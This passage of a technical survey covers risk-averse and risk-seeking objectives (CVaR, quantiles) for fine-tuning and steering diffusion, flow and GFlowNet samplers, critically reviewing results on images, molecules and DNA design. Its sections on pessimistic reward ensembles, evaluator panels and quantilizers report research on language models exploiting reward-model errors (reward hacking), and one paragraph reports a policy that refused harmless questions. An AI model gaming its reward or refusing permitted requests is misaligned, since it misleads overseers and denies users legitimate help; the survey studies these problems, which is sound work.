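where t_old is the α-quantile of the current sampler. If η = τ, this is the TFFT formula with the current quantile as the threshold. Because every round changes the quantile, the next round aims at a different target. In a small simulation of the upper-tail version, Wang and colleagues saw the distribution swing back and forth before it settled on the one that their formula gives directly.

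They say that Flow Density Control needs K full fine-tuning runs for K rounds, while TFFT needs only one. But a round can be much shorter than a full run. In their main molecule experiment, De Santi and colleagues used ten rounds of two gradient steps each, compared with 240 steps for the ordinary fine-tuning baseline.

De Santi and colleagues prove that if the objective is concave in the distribution and every round is exact, the gap to the optimum shrinks in proportion to 1/K. Otherwise, they guarantee only convergence to a stationary point, which may not be the best one. Upper-tail CVaR is concave and lower-tail CVaR is not, though they list them the other way round. For example, if one sampler always scores 1 and another always scores 2, their lower-tail CVaRs at 0.1 are 1 and 2. A sampler that picks one of the two at random each time has a CVaR of only 1, because its worst tenth consists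 entirely of ones. Concavity would require at least 1.5, the average of the two CVaRs.

Mixing two samplers is easy to confuse with diversifying across positions held together, which CVaR rewards because it is superadditive. But a mixture delivers only one object, drawn from one of the samplers, so a high reward from one can't offset a low reward from the other.

The stronger guarantee therefore fails for the objective a risk-averse developer would choose. In the three-score example, Flow Density Control starts with the pretrained quantile of 1 and keeps it, which is correct at τ = 1 but wrong at τ = 0.6.

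Still, Flow Density Control did well on a toy problem that De Santi and colleagues designed to separate the two objectives. The pretrained model starts on a high-cost plateau. A region of moderate cost lies on one side, and a region of mostly low cost, crossed by narrow stripes of extreme cost, lies on the other. Adjoint Matching, a standard method for raising the expected reward, moved the model into the mostly low-cost region. Its average cost fell, but the mean cost of its worst 1% of samples rose from 262.5 to 288.2. Two rounds of Flow Density Control moved the model to the moderate region instead and reduced the mean cost of the worst 1% to 90.0.

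### Steering a frozen model

Fine-tuning is expensive, and it is impossible for someone who has no access to the model's weights. Liang and Yu leave the model unchanged and intervene while it generates. Their objective combines the mean and CVaR:

(1 − λ) · E[r] + λ · CVaR_α(r) − τ · KL

Setting λ = 0 gives the usual objective and λ = 1 gives pure CVaR. In the three-score example, λ = 0.5 lowers the failure rate to 0.02% and raises the share of excellent objects to 31%. The mean is 1.31, so the mixture recovers about half of the drop in the mean under pure CVaR while still removing nearly all failures.

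The same threshold trick applies here. Fixing t gives each finished object a risk-adjusted score that existing steering methods can use. Liang and Yu mostly use SVDD. At every denoising step, the frozen model generates several candidates for the next, slightly cleaner state. A separate network estimates how well each candidate is likely to turn out, and the sampler picks one at random, favouring those with better estimates.

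The network should estimate the average of exp(score/τ) over all the ways a candidate might turn out. In the experiments, Liang and Yu instead estimate the average score and exponentiate that, and they acknowledge that the two generally differ. Suppose τ = 1 and a half-finished image is equally likely to end up with no penalty or with a penalty of 10. The exact rule gives it a weight of about 0.5, while the practical rule gives it exp(−5), or about 0.007. This again replaces an ordinary mean with a geometric one. The sampler therefore avoids partial images whose outcome is uncertain, even when later steps could still steer them away from the bad outcome. This second kind of caution is unintended, and setting λ to zero wouldn't remove it.

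Liang and Yu first tested the method on a two-dimensional distribution with very heavy tails and a cost capped at 50. They drew 1,000 samples in each of ten runs, with ten candidates at each of 60 steps.

| Sampler | Mean cost | Mean of the worst fifth | Share above the pretrained 80th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 2.37 | 8.38 | 19.4% |
| Steered by the mean (λ = 0) | 0.71 | 1.34 | 1.95% |
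| Steered by CVaR (λ = 1) | 0.59 | 1.02 | None in 10,000 |

A count of zero in 10,000 does not show that the rate is zero, and a larger test with the same settings found a rate of 0.004%. Intermediate values of λ gave intermediate results.

Surprisingly, CVaR steering also achieved a lower mean cost than mean steering, probably because the two samplers had the same τ but not the same strength. Liang and Yu's threshold was a cost of about 0.96, slightly below the pretrained median of 1.00, so more than half of the pretrained outputs lay in the penalised region. In that region, at α = 0.2, the pressure is five times as strong as under the mean objective. Liang and Yu made a fairer comparison by testing both methods at four values of τ, and CVaR steering produced fewer high-cost samples at each. It also offered a better trade-off between avoiding high costs and staying in regions that are likely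 under the pretrained model. They warn that CVaR steering doesn't guarantee a lower mean, because its objective treats all samples on the good side of the threshold equally.

The finite-sample guarantees in the paper's title offer little practical assurance here. The final bound multiplies the value network's error by a factor that grows exponentially with the range of costs divided by τα. For the synthetic test, this factor is more than 10¹⁰⁰. The bound also assumes that each step samples exactly from the ideal distribution, but in the experiments each step chooses among ten candidates.

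### Results on images

Both groups tested versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a public text-to-image model, and reported the mean score of the worst fifth of images. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned it using rewards from ImageReward, a network trained on human preferences. They gave each method 82 GPU hours, so Flow Density Control had to split the same 1,600 training steps between two rounds. Liang and Yu kept the model frozen and steered its images for the prompt "cat", once toward smaller compressed files and once toward a higher predicted aesthetic score.

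| Experiment | Method | Mean score | Mean of the worst fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, ImageReward | Pretrained | 0.271 | −1.147 |
| | Fine-tuned on the mean | 0.852 | −0.370 |
| | Flow Density Control | 0.633 | −0.604 |
| | TFFT | 0.850 | −0.306 |
| Liang and Yu, compressibility | Pretrained | −96.0 | −123.4 |
| | Steered by the mean | −73.0 | −89.7 |
| | Steered by CVaR | −67.1 | −78.4 |
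| Liang and Yu, aesthetic score | Pretrained | 5.885 | 5.460 |
| | Steered by the mean | 5.917 | 5.515 |
| | Steered by CVaR | 5.929 | 5.534 |

Ordinary fine-tuning produced most of the improvement in ImageReward's tail, raising the worst fifth by 0.78. TFFT added another 0.06. Each figure has a reported uncertainty of about 0.03, so the ranges just overlap, and Wang and colleagues' phrase "significantly improves" is too strong. TFFT's images were also slightly less varied. Liang and Yu's compressibility result is much clearer, with a tail gain of 11 points over mean steering and standard errors of 0.3 or less, and they found similar results for dogs and rabbits. But compressibility is an easy target and a poor measure of image quality, and the gain on the aesthetic score was only 0.02.

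TFFT's results also fall well short of what its formula implies. Wang and colleagues report a threshold of about 0.70. A perfectly trained sampler would put only a fifth of its images below that, most of them close to it, but the actual worst fifth averages −0.31. The threshold is also puzzling because they say they multiplied ImageReward by 100 and kept τ at 1. Those settings would make the penalty so steep that F would still be rising at 0.70, whereas 0.70 is about right for the unscaled score. The experiment may therefore have used a threshold that doesn't maximise the stated objective.

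Difficult prompts could explain part of the shortfall. The formula treats all outputs as one pool, in which the sampler can replace any bad image with a better one. But users choose a text-to-image model's prompts, and a difficult prompt may allow few good images. If the worst fifth consists mostly of images for difficult prompts, its low scores come from the prompts rather than from the model's randomness. Liang and Yu avoid this problem by testing one prompt at a time.

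### Seeking the best outputs instead

In a search for new molecules, failures are cheap and one exceptional candidate can justify the whole project. The developer then cares about the mean of the best fraction α. Wang and colleagues' derivation works here too, with [r − t]₊ in place of −[t − r]₊:

q_t(x) ∝ p₀(x) · exp([r(x) − t]₊ / (τα))

The best t now minimises its function instead of maximising it. This function is convex, so a gradient search can't get stuck at a local minimum that isn't the global one.

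In the three-score example, a developer who wants the best possible top tenth has no reason to change the model, because that tenth already consists of excellent objects. Optimizing the top half instead changes the probabilities to 3% failures, 47% ordinary objects and 50% excellent ones. The ratio of failures to ordinary objects stays the same, because neither counts towards the objective.

De Santi and colleagues also built a toy problem for this case, with a safe region of fairly high rewards and a region of mostly low rewards with a few thin spikes of extreme reward. Fine-tuning to maximize the mean reward moved the model to the safe region, and the average reward of its best 1% of outputs fell from 66.6 to 55.5. Flow Density Control moved the model towards the spikes and raised that average to 596.1.

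On real molecules the differences are smaller. De Santi and colleagues fine-tuned FlowMol, a flow model for three-dimensional molecules, to generate structures with low computed energy. The model had been pretrained on QM9, a dataset of small molecules. Flow Density Control was set to optimize the top 0.2% of samples and reached an average score of 41.8 there, compared with 39.7 for fine-tuning on the mean, but its overall mean was lower, at 27.5 compared with 29.1.

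Wang and colleagues used a later FlowMol model, trained on drug-like molecules, and aimed at the top tenth. They drew 2,000 molecules in each of three runs and scored only those that passed a chemical validity check.

| Method | Mean score | Mean of the top tenth | Valid molecules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 21.9 | 161.5 ± 10.6 | 87.4% |
| Fine-tuned on the mean | 29.8 | 167.1 ± 7.2 | 78.3% |
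| Flow Density Control, 3 rounds | 29.7 | 172.5 ± 11.8 | 82.7% |
| TFFT | 27.1 | 183.4 ± 15.8 | 85.7% |

TFFT has the highest average for the top tenth of molecules, but the ranges overlap, and its advantage may depend on very few molecules. Between roughly the 94th and 99th percentiles, the ranking of the methods changes, and even the pretrained model sometimes scores higher than TFFT. The best TFFT molecule scored 5,059, compared with 2,012 for Flow Density Control and 1,069 for fine-tuning on the mean. If that molecule came from one of the three scored runs, it alone raised that run's top-tenth average by almost 30 points and the reported figure by about 10, which is close to TFFT's entire 11-point lead over Flow Density Control.

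Aiming at a thin upper tail also makes training harder. The new score is flat below the threshold, so the model cannot learn from objects there how to improve, and at first very few objects lie above it. Wang and colleagues therefore began with the ordinary mean objective and gradually narrowed the target to the top 10%. In a separate test with five runs per setting, 81% of molecules were valid when the target was the top 10%. This fell to 69% for the top 5% and 62% for the top 1%, with large differences between runs.

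The threshold search has a related weakness, because it can use only objects that the pretrained model already produces. Wang and colleagues show this in a two-dimensional test where the score is the sum of two independent standard normal variables, so the ideal sampler can be worked out exactly. With τ = 1 and the top fifth as the target, the ideal sampler's best fifth should average 10, but their calculation from pretrained samples gives 6.31. A score of 10 is about seven standard deviations above the pretrained mean, and a batch of 10,000 samples would contain nothing near it. The lower-tail version doesn't have this problem in the same test. Its worst fifth averages 1.23, as the exact formula predicts, compared with 0.03 for the sampler that maximises the mean. The two samplers' overall means are almost equal, at 2.00 and 2.03 respectively.

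An upper-tail objective also makes the model depend heavily on the most extreme scores, which are the most likely to be wrong. Wang and colleagues discard invalid molecules partly because the energy calculation sometimes gives such molecules impossibly good values. A molecule that scores 5,059 when the average is 27 could be a remarkable discovery or another such error that passed the validity check.

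## When the reward itself is in doubt

Fine-tuning for the tail treats every score as correct, but a developer may have reason to doubt the scores. Graders may disagree about an object, the weights on their opinions may be guesses, or a learned reward model may be wrong about objects unlike its training data.

In each case, a developer can write down a distribution over the scores that one fixed object might deserve and apply a risk measure to that distribution. Quantile flows can learn the distribution of a noisy reward from repeated scoring, but they can't learn this one that way. It has to come from another source, such as extra graders or several reward models.

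### Tail aversion as distrust of the probabilities

Suppose outcome i has probability pᵢ and reward rᵢ, and an opponent can replace the probabilities with new ones, qᵢ, as long as no qᵢ exceeds pᵢ/α. The lowest mean reward the opponent can reach is CVaR at level α.

To prove it, take any threshold b. A reward r is never less than b − [b − r]₊, where [b − r]₊ is the shortfall below b. Averaging over the opponent's probabilities gives

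E_q[r] ≥ b − E_q[[b − r]₊] ≥ b − (1/α) · E_p[[b − r]₊]

The last step holds because shortfalls are never negative and no qᵢ exceeds pᵢ/α. Both inequalities hold for every b, and by Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, the largest value of the right-hand side over b is CVaR_α. So the opponent can't push the expected reward below CVaR_α. The opponent can reach CVaR_α by multiplying the probability of the worst fraction α of outcomes by 1/α and setting the rest to zero.

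For the lottery at α = 0.5, the opponent can double the 0.3 chance of the bad reward to 0.6, which makes the expected reward 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 2.6 = 1.10, equal to the CVaR from before. A developer who fears bad luck and one who suspects that the stated probabilities are too low by up to a factor of 1/α therefore have the same objective. But the opponent can't give weight to an outcome whose stated probability is zero, so CVaR doesn't protect against failures missing from the stated distribution.

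The factor of 1/α also magnifies mistakes in the reward. If every outcome deserves a reward of 1 and a faulty grader records 0 for 5% of them, the mean falls to 0.95 but CVaR at 0.1 falls to 0.5. In *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, Ni and Lai (2026) prove an upper limit on the loss in CVaR when rewards are learned from human comparisons and an adversary has flipped some of the answers. The part of the limit due to sampling error grows with √(1/α), and the part due to flipped answers grows with 1/α. Moving from the mean to CVaR at 0.1 therefore multiplies the first part by about 3.2 and the second by 10. Their algorithm gives less weight to comparisons in directions where the reward estimate is still poor, which reduced the loss under four kinds of attack in simulations.

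### Four graders with guessed weights

Suppose four graders score every molecule from 0 to 1, and the developer weights the graders at 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. One molecule gets uneven scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, and another gets more even scores of 0.7, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6.

| Rule | Uneven molecule | Even molecule | Uneven molecule's share of draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 0.80 | 0.67 | 54% |
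| CVaR at 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 52% |
| CVaR at 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 46% |
| CVaR at 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 14% |
| Average, after moving up to 20 points of weight | 0.64 | 0.65 | 50% |
| CVaR at 0.5, after moving up to 20 points of weight | 0.38 | 0.60 | 39% |

At α = 0.25, the opponent can raise a grader's weight at most fourfold. It raises the weight of the harshest grader, who gave 0.1, from 10% to 40% and puts the remaining 60% on the grader who gave 0.8. The uneven molecule is then worth 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.52.

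The last two rows show a different kind of doubt, in which up to 20 percentage points of weight may move from any graders to any others. This limit is called the ambiguity radius. The two kinds of doubt differ a lot for a grader with a small weight. A weight of 1% can rise only to 4% under the fourfold cap, but to 21% under the radius.

Ribeiro dos Santos and Pöhner use both CVaR and a radius in their drug-design rewards. Their graders are the different shapes of a protein, with weights that come from simulations. Because these weights contain errors, the researchers take the lowest CVaR over all the weights within the radius.

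Besides the floor on the combined score, vetoes exclude any molecule that binds to a forbidden shape of the protein, such as a shape in which an intended inhibitor would switch the protein on.

### Results in synthetic worlds

Their tests score candidates with formulas rather than by docking real molecules, and the worlds have only 1,024 to 65,536 candidates. The table shows how much of the ideal sampler's probability falls on candidates that meet every requirement, averaged over eight worlds. "Both" is the best combination of CVaR level and radius, and "pure worst case" uses the most extreme settings.

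| Requirement | Weighted average | CVaR only | Radius only | Both | Pure worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bind every shape | 2.5% | 5.7% | 5.2% | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| Clear a floor | 5.8% | 54.7% | 51.1% | 60.3% | 60.1% |
| Avoid vetoed shapes | 2.8% | 5.7% | 5.3% | 6.1% | 6.1% |
| Do well within and across groups of shapes | 2.5% | 5.7% | 5.6% | 6.3% | 6.9% |

The paper's headline result, 2 to 10 times more probability, comes from comparing "both" with the weighted average. But the pure worst case does about as well as "both" everywhere and slightly better for groups of shapes, so the intermediate settings don't produce more satisfactory candidates. They do give control over how much variety the sampler gives up, and for the plain and veto requirements the researchers found that the gain came with almost no loss of variety.

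They also say neither setting alone matches the two together. For the plain requirement, this probably depends on which levels they tried, because CVaR at a level equal to the smallest weight is already the lowest score.

The next table gives the share of probability that the single network for all settings misplaced. For comparison, it also gives the error that a perfect sampler would appear to have if judged from a limited number of draws. The last two columns come from a separate test in which good candidates were rarer and each setting had its own trained network.

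| Requirement | Misplaced by the network | Apparent error of a perfect sampler | Good regions found with uniform draws | Good regions found with replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bind every shape | 4% | 11% | 100% | 76% |
| Clear a floor | 20% | 7% | 99.8% | 39% |
| Avoid vetoed shapes | 17% | 10% | 99.9% | 73% |
| Do well within and across groups of shapes | 7% | 11% | 99.8% | 53% |

The paper reports errors of 0.37 to 2.7 times those of a perfect sampler. Ratios below 1 are possible only because the network's error is computed exactly, while the perfect sampler's error comes entirely from sampling noise. A larger evaluation sample would reduce that noise and raise every ratio. The share of misplaced probability is easier to interpret, and a fifth is a lot to misplace when the floor is meant to keep bad candidates out.

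A network can also fit well overall and still miss good regions. In the sparse floor test, the network trained with replay misplaced about 15% of the probability, and the one trained with uniform draws misplaced about 26%, but the replay-trained network found far fewer of the good regions.

Some problems remained after longer training. When one shape had most of the weight, the floor network's error stayed at 3.2 times the sampling noise even after the researchers tripled the training budget. With vetoes, the error grew from 1.4 to 2.1 times the noise as the grid became finer, because there was more boundary to learn around the forbidden points. When a separate goal such as drug-likeness made up 90% of the reward, the risk settings hardly affected the target for the plain and veto requirements.

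The networks also performed poorly when the scores were noisy, so the researchers advise accounting for the noise with a larger ambiguity radius. That can help when the graders' errors differ. But the radius changes only how much weight each grader gets, so if all of them overrate a molecule by 0.1, every weighted average of their scores does too.

### Pessimism over several reward models

When a language model exploits mistakes in its reward model, the reward model's scores keep rising while a better measure of quality stalls or falls. This is called over-optimisation or reward hacking. One common defence is to train several reward models and treat their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty.

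Coste and colleagues tried three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from one formula. Their opponent may reweight the reward models without any cap but pays a penalty of τ times the KL divergence from equal weights. The resulting value is

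−τ · log E[exp(−r/τ)]

This is the certainty equivalent of exponential utility with λ = 1/τ, so it approaches the mean as τ grows and the minimum as τ shrinks. If the scores are normally distributed, it equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2τ. For simplicity, Hahami and colleagues use the same τ for the opponent and for the penalty for moving away from the pretrained model, though they note that the two could differ.

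Suppose eight of ten reward models give an answer 3 and the other two give it 0, so the mean is 2.4.

| τ | Exact formula | Mean minus variance/(2τ) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.24 | 2.24 |
| 1 | 1.43 | 1.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.32 | −1.60 |

At τ = 0.2 the variance rule gives −1.60, below every score in the ensemble. Hahami and colleagues still recommend this rule as the default for small ensembles, although they calculate that a variance estimated from five models is typically off by about 71%. They suggest CVaR for heavy-tailed scores. Their paper is purely theoretical, so it doesn't show which rule trains better models.

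If we instead average the sampling weights exp(r/τ), the sampler becomes risk-seeking, as it does with noisy scores. At τ = 1, this gives the disputed answer a value of 2.79.

According to Hahami and colleagues' summary, Coste and colleagues found that the pessimistic rules reduced over-optimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues reached similar conclusions, but found that ensemble members can fail in the same ways, and that taking the minimum can work less well than taking the mean when the ensemble is small or its members are too similar.

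Recent work applies pessimism at other points in the process:

- *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains the reward model itself to give low scores to answers that a policy found by drawing several and keeping the best. The aim is a reward that developers can maximise without a KL penalty.
- *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) draws several answers and picks the one with the highest lower confidence bound on its reward. Its theorem makes the loss from a wrong pick shrink in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the amount of data.
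- *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) concerns a method that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. Each trained policy implies a reward through its log-probabilities relative to the starting model, and the paper takes the lowest implied reward across an ensemble.

### Reward models that predict a distribution

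A single reward model can also output a distribution of scores. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (2024) trains such a model with the pinball loss, which quantile flows also use. Policy training can then use a low quantile as the reward, or average several low quantiles to approximate CVaR. If the model predicts a rating of 5 with probability 80% and 1 otherwise, the mean is 4.2, CVaR at 0.5 is 3.4 and the 0.1-quantile is 1. An answer predicted to receive a 4 with certainty has a lower mean but a higher CVaR and 0.1-quantile.

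*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) tested a related approach that subtracts a penalty for predicted uncertainty during reinforcement learning. With a language model of about 3 billion parameters, a penalty weight of 10 reduced over-optimisation and gave the best results. In two examples, the policy trained on an ordinary reward model was so cautious that it refused harmless questions, while the policy trained with the penalty answered them. These results are encouraging, but they come from one small model and one set of prompts.

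A spread in predicted reward can reflect disagreement among people about an answer or the reward model's own uncertainty. Only the model's uncertainty has much to do with over-optimisation, and it is also harder to predict. Over-optimisation pushes a policy towards answers unlike the training data, where the low quantile is as unreliable as the mean and both can be wrong even when the predicted spread is narrow.

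### Finding the choices that depend on reward errors

A researcher can find out which of a sampler's choices would change under a different but equally plausible reward, instead of making the sampler cautious. In *Interpretable epistemic uncertainty decomposition in sequential generative models via polynomial chaos surrogates* (2025), Nartallo-Kaluarachchi, Ubaru and colleagues trained 50 GFlowNets to choose conditions for a chemical reaction, each with a reward model trained on a different 30% of the data. They then fitted a polynomial that predicts how the sampler's probabilities change with the reward, so they could examine thousands more rewards without further training.

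They conclude that the choice of catalyst is robust and the choice of additive fragile, because the total variance of the policy was about 71 for catalysts and 179 for additives. But there were 4 catalysts and 24 additives, so if the total is a sum over the options, the variance per option was higher for catalysts. Their molecule test makes a fairer comparison, since each of the five positions had the same 20 fragments to choose from. The variance was highest for the linker, the piece that joins the others, at 28 compared with 14 to 19 elsewhere. A chemist could use these variances to decide which measurements to make next.

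### Errors that every judge shares

All these methods rely on variation among reward estimates, so none can detect an error that all the estimates share. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves this for panels of judges. Suppose every judge overrates confident-sounding answers by one point. Their scores are the same as they would be if confident answers were one point better, so no calculation on the scores can tell the two cases apart. For these answers, the minimum score across judges is also one point too high, and the variance is unaffected.

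Partly correlated errors also limit how much a panel of judges can reduce error. If any two judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging four judges reduces the error variance only to 62.5% of a single judge's, and no number of judges can bring it below 50%. In one test with real reward models, four judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones.

Detecting a shared error takes outside evidence, such as checking the answer to a mathematics problem. Afrin and Shihab did this with school-level problems. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and five judges were used to pick one. Of the 120 test problems, 44 had a correct answer among the 32. The plain mean of the judges picked a correct answer 12 times, the minimum and the variance penalty 13 times each, and the single judge that had looked best beforehand 9 times. Averaged over all the possible panels, five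 judges beat one by 2.8 percentage points, with an interval from 0.3 to 5.8. Using several judges helped a little, and any further benefit from pessimism was too small for this test to detect.

### Quantilizers

A developer who can't tell where the reward is wrong can also limit how far the sampler exploits it. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a way to do this, the quantilizer, for a 2016 workshop, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her results. The developer chooses a base distribution γ over actions, such as what a person would probably do, and a fraction q. The quantilizer ranks the actions by estimated expected utility and draws one at random, according to γ, from the top fraction q.

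A quantilizer guards against errors in the utility function. It isn't averse to noise in the reward because, as in *QGFN*, the quantile ranks actions rather than outcomes.

The guarantee takes one line to derive. Restricting γ to its top fraction q multiplies the probability of any action by at most 1/q. If c(a) is a cost that the utility function misses, and is never negative, then

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ γ(a)c(a) = (1/q) · E_γ[c]

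where Q is the quantilizer's distribution. A 0.1-quantilizer therefore has at most 10 times the expected hidden cost of the base distribution, whatever the cost function is.

CVaR has the same cap on reweighting, but it makes the worst outcomes more likely, while the quantilizer makes the apparently best actions more likely. CVaR at level q is the lowest mean that any reweighting within the cap can produce. The quantilizer's distribution is one of these reweightings, so its mean true value can't be lower than the CVaR of true value at level q under the base distribution. Quantilizing also achieves the highest expected utility possible under the cap, because it gives the top actions the full multiple.

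Suppose people choose a disastrous plan once in 1,000 times and it causes a loss of 1,000, so the base distribution's expected loss is 1. Suppose also that a faulty utility function ranks this plan first. A maximiser always chooses it, and a 0.1-quantilizer chooses it 1% of the time, for an expected loss of 10. A KL-regularised sampler with τ = 1 would choose it 96% of the time if the faulty score were 10 and every other plan scored 0, because a high enough score can outweigh the KL penalty for departing from the base distribution. A quantilizer uses only the order of the scores, so raising the faulty score further wouldn't make it choose the plan more often.

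Drawing N candidates from the base distribution and keeping the best gives a similar guarantee, because an action can't be chosen unless it is in the batch, and its chance of being there is at most N times its base probability. Afrin and Shihab's selection from 32 answers can therefore make an answer at most 32 times as likely as it was under the base distribution. This method takes a lot of computation when good actions are very rare, since allowing a millionfold increase takes a million draws. In a comment on a newsletter published by the research organisation Forethought, an author of a proposal for risk-averse AI calls training a quantilizer an open problem.

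The guarantee depends on the quality of the base distribution and holds only if all hidden effects are costs. *when to use quantilization*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, covers other cases. If hidden losses have a known limit, maximising can be better. If hidden gains and losses are both unlimited, only copying the base distribution gives any guarantee. For example, if half of ordinary actions have a hidden benefit of 1,000 and half have a hidden cost of 1,000, copying them gives an average hidden effect of zero. A 0.5-quantilizer could choose only from the harmful half and lose 1,000 every time.

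Repeated use also weakens the cap. A sampler that picks from the top half at each of 20 steps can make a particular sequence 2²⁰ (about a million) times as likely as under the base distribution. If the developer instead ranks finished sequences and draws from the top half, the factor is still 2, but the sampler has to compare finished sequences before it takes the first step.

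## When the environment is random: risk across several steps

In every sampler so far, the chosen action has determined the next state. In a real synthesis, or a game against an opponent, the same action can lead to different states. *Stochastic Generative Flow Networks* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of making proteins from pools of short DNA strands, which can also produce variants of the protein the chemist ordered.

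Randomness of this kind can make the usual GFlowNet target unreachable. It can also lead a cautious planner to abandon its own plan halfway.

### A target that no policy can reach

Suppose the toy sampler has already chosen the ring, leaving two possible products: ring–fluorine, with a reward of 6, and ring–chlorine, with a reward of 2. Sampling in proportion to reward means producing ring–fluorine 75% of the time. Now suppose each reaction has a 30% chance of attaching the other atom. Always choosing fluorine then produces ring–fluorine 70% of the time, and any other policy produces it less often, so no policy can reach 75%.

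Bengio and colleagues state the general result as Proposition 49 of *GFlowNet Foundations*. Any policy in a random environment still defines a valid flow, but there may be no policy whose final flows equal the rewards. Their proof uses the extreme case of an object that has a positive reward but is never produced by the environment.

Even when the target is reachable, a sampler that doesn't account for the misfires will miss it. Pan and colleagues describe a problem in which two outcomes should appear 1/3 and 2/3 of the time, but a standard GFlowNet produces them 5/12 and 7/12 of the time. Those figures fit a network that picks its two actions 1/3 and 2/3 of the time, if each action misfires in a quarter of cases. To hit the target, the network would have to pick the first action only 1/6 of the time.

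### Two ways to repair the flow

Stochastic GFlowNets, the method of Pan and colleagues, split each step in two. The sampler first picks an action, which leads to a halfway state such as "ring, fluorine requested". The environment then moves from there to the next real state. Both moves carry flow, but the network can change only the first. Writing π for the policy and P for the environment's probabilities, the condition is

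F(s) · π(a | s) · P(s′ | s, a) = F(s′) · π_B(s, a | s′)

where π_B is the backward policy, which divides the flow into s′ among the actions that could have led there. A second network learns P from the transitions that training has already recorded. If the whole system of equations has a solution, the sampler draws objects in exact proportion to reward. With 30% misfires it has none, so the loss can't reach zero, and the policy that training settles on depends on which states it happens to visit.

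Jiralerspong and colleagues give up exact proportionality in return for equations that always have a solution. In their Expected Flow Networks, a state where the sampler chooses still has a flow equal to the sum of its children's flows. A state where the environment moves has the average of its children's flows:

F(s) = Σ P(s′ | s) · F(s′)

On a tree, one can compute every flow backwards from the rewards, so there is exactly one solution. The sampler then picks each action in proportion to the expected total reward beyond it. If actions misfire 30% of the time, the fluorine action has an expected reward of 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.8 and the chlorine action has 3.2, so the sampler picks the fluorine action 60% of the time.

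| | 20% misfires | 30% misfires |
|---|---|---|
| Target share of ring–fluorine | 75% | 75% |
| Highest share any policy can reach | 80% | 70% |
| Share if the sampler ignores misfires | 65% | 60% |
| Share from a Stochastic GFlowNet | 75% | No exact solution |
| Share from an Expected Flow Network | 59% | 54% |

In this example the Expected Flow Network is further from the target than a sampler that ignores the problem, and it misses the target even where a Stochastic GFlowNet would match it. Raising the rewards to a very high power doesn't help much, because the flow of each action then depends almost entirely on its chance of producing ring–fluorine. With 20% misfires those chances are 80% and 20%, so the network selects fluorine 80% of the time and produces ring–fluorine 68% of the time, while selecting fluorine every time would produce it 80% of the time.

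A designer who cares about the final proportions should therefore try a Stochastic GFlowNet first. However, its conditions are much harder to meet on the trees that Jiralerspong and colleagues use, where the state includes the whole history. In such a tree, "asked for fluorine and got it" is a separate state from "asked for chlorine and got fluorine". After a request for fluorine, the two possible results must receive flow in the environment's ratio of 70 to 30, but their rewards are in the ratio 75 to 25.

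### The comparison on protein design

Both groups tested their methods on designing an eight-letter DNA sequence that binds strongly to a particular protein. A neural network estimates the binding strength f, and the reward is f raised to a power β. At each step the sampler appends a letter, and with probability α the environment replaces it with a random one.

Jiralerspong and colleagues added their method to the published code of Pan and colleagues and ran every method with five random seeds. When β was large, Expected Flow Networks found more distinct high-scoring sequences, and their best sequences scored higher. The advantage tended to be greatest when α was large too. This fits the theory, because a sharply peaked target gives some sequences a higher probability than any policy can reach when α is large. At α = 0.5, for example, the chosen letter survives with probability 0.625, so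 no policy can produce any one sequence more than 0.625⁸, or 2.3%, of the time.

The comparison doesn't show which method samples more faithfully, because it measured only the number of distinct good sequences and the mean reward of the best 100 of 2,048 samples (the top 5%). There are only 65,536 possible sequences, so the researchers could have compared the full distributions. A sampler that took more risks could also score higher on the top-5% measure.

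Pan and colleagues had reported that Stochastic GFlowNets beat soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement-learning method that rewards randomness in its actions. Jiralerspong and colleagues' results weaken this part of the earlier evidence, because their own version of soft actor-critic often did better than the Stochastic GFlowNet.

The evidence for Stochastic GFlowNets over ordinary ones is stronger. Pan and colleagues compared the two on antimicrobial peptides up to 60 amino acids long, with α = 0.1. Averaged over three runs, their method found 19.5 distinct high-scoring candidates, and its best 100 had a mean reward of 0.834. The figures for a standard GFlowNet were 3.0 and 0.748. A version of their method based on trajectory balance did worse on large or very random grids, probably because a loss computed over a whole path accumulates the randomness of every step.

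### When a sampler mistakes luck for choice

Averaging the flow makes an Expected Flow Network risk-neutral in R and therefore, as with noisy rewards, risk-seeking in the score f from which R is computed. In the protein task, suppose β = 3 and one action leads to a sequence with f = 0.7, while another leads to f = 1 or f = 0.1 with equal chance. The gamble has the lower mean score, 0.55. But cubing the scores gives it an expected reward of about 0.50, compared with 0.34 for the certain action, so the sampler samples the gamble 59% of the time.

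The same effect appears in an older and more popular way of training decision-makers. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, describes it as inferring which actions the agent probably took, given that everything went well. He gives each step a yes-or-no variable for whether it was optimal, with the probability of a yes proportional to exp(r), and conditions on every step being optimal. A path then has probability proportional to its chance under the environment's rules times the exponential of its total score.

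If actions always have their intended effect, this is the familiar KL-regularised solution with a uniform starting model and τ = 1. If the environment is random, conditioning on success changes the agent's beliefs about the environment as well as its actions. The value V of the next state enters the value of an action as

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + log E[exp(V(s′))]

and the exponential lets one excellent outcome outweigh many bad ones. Levine explains the error as an assumption that the agent has some control over the environment's dice.

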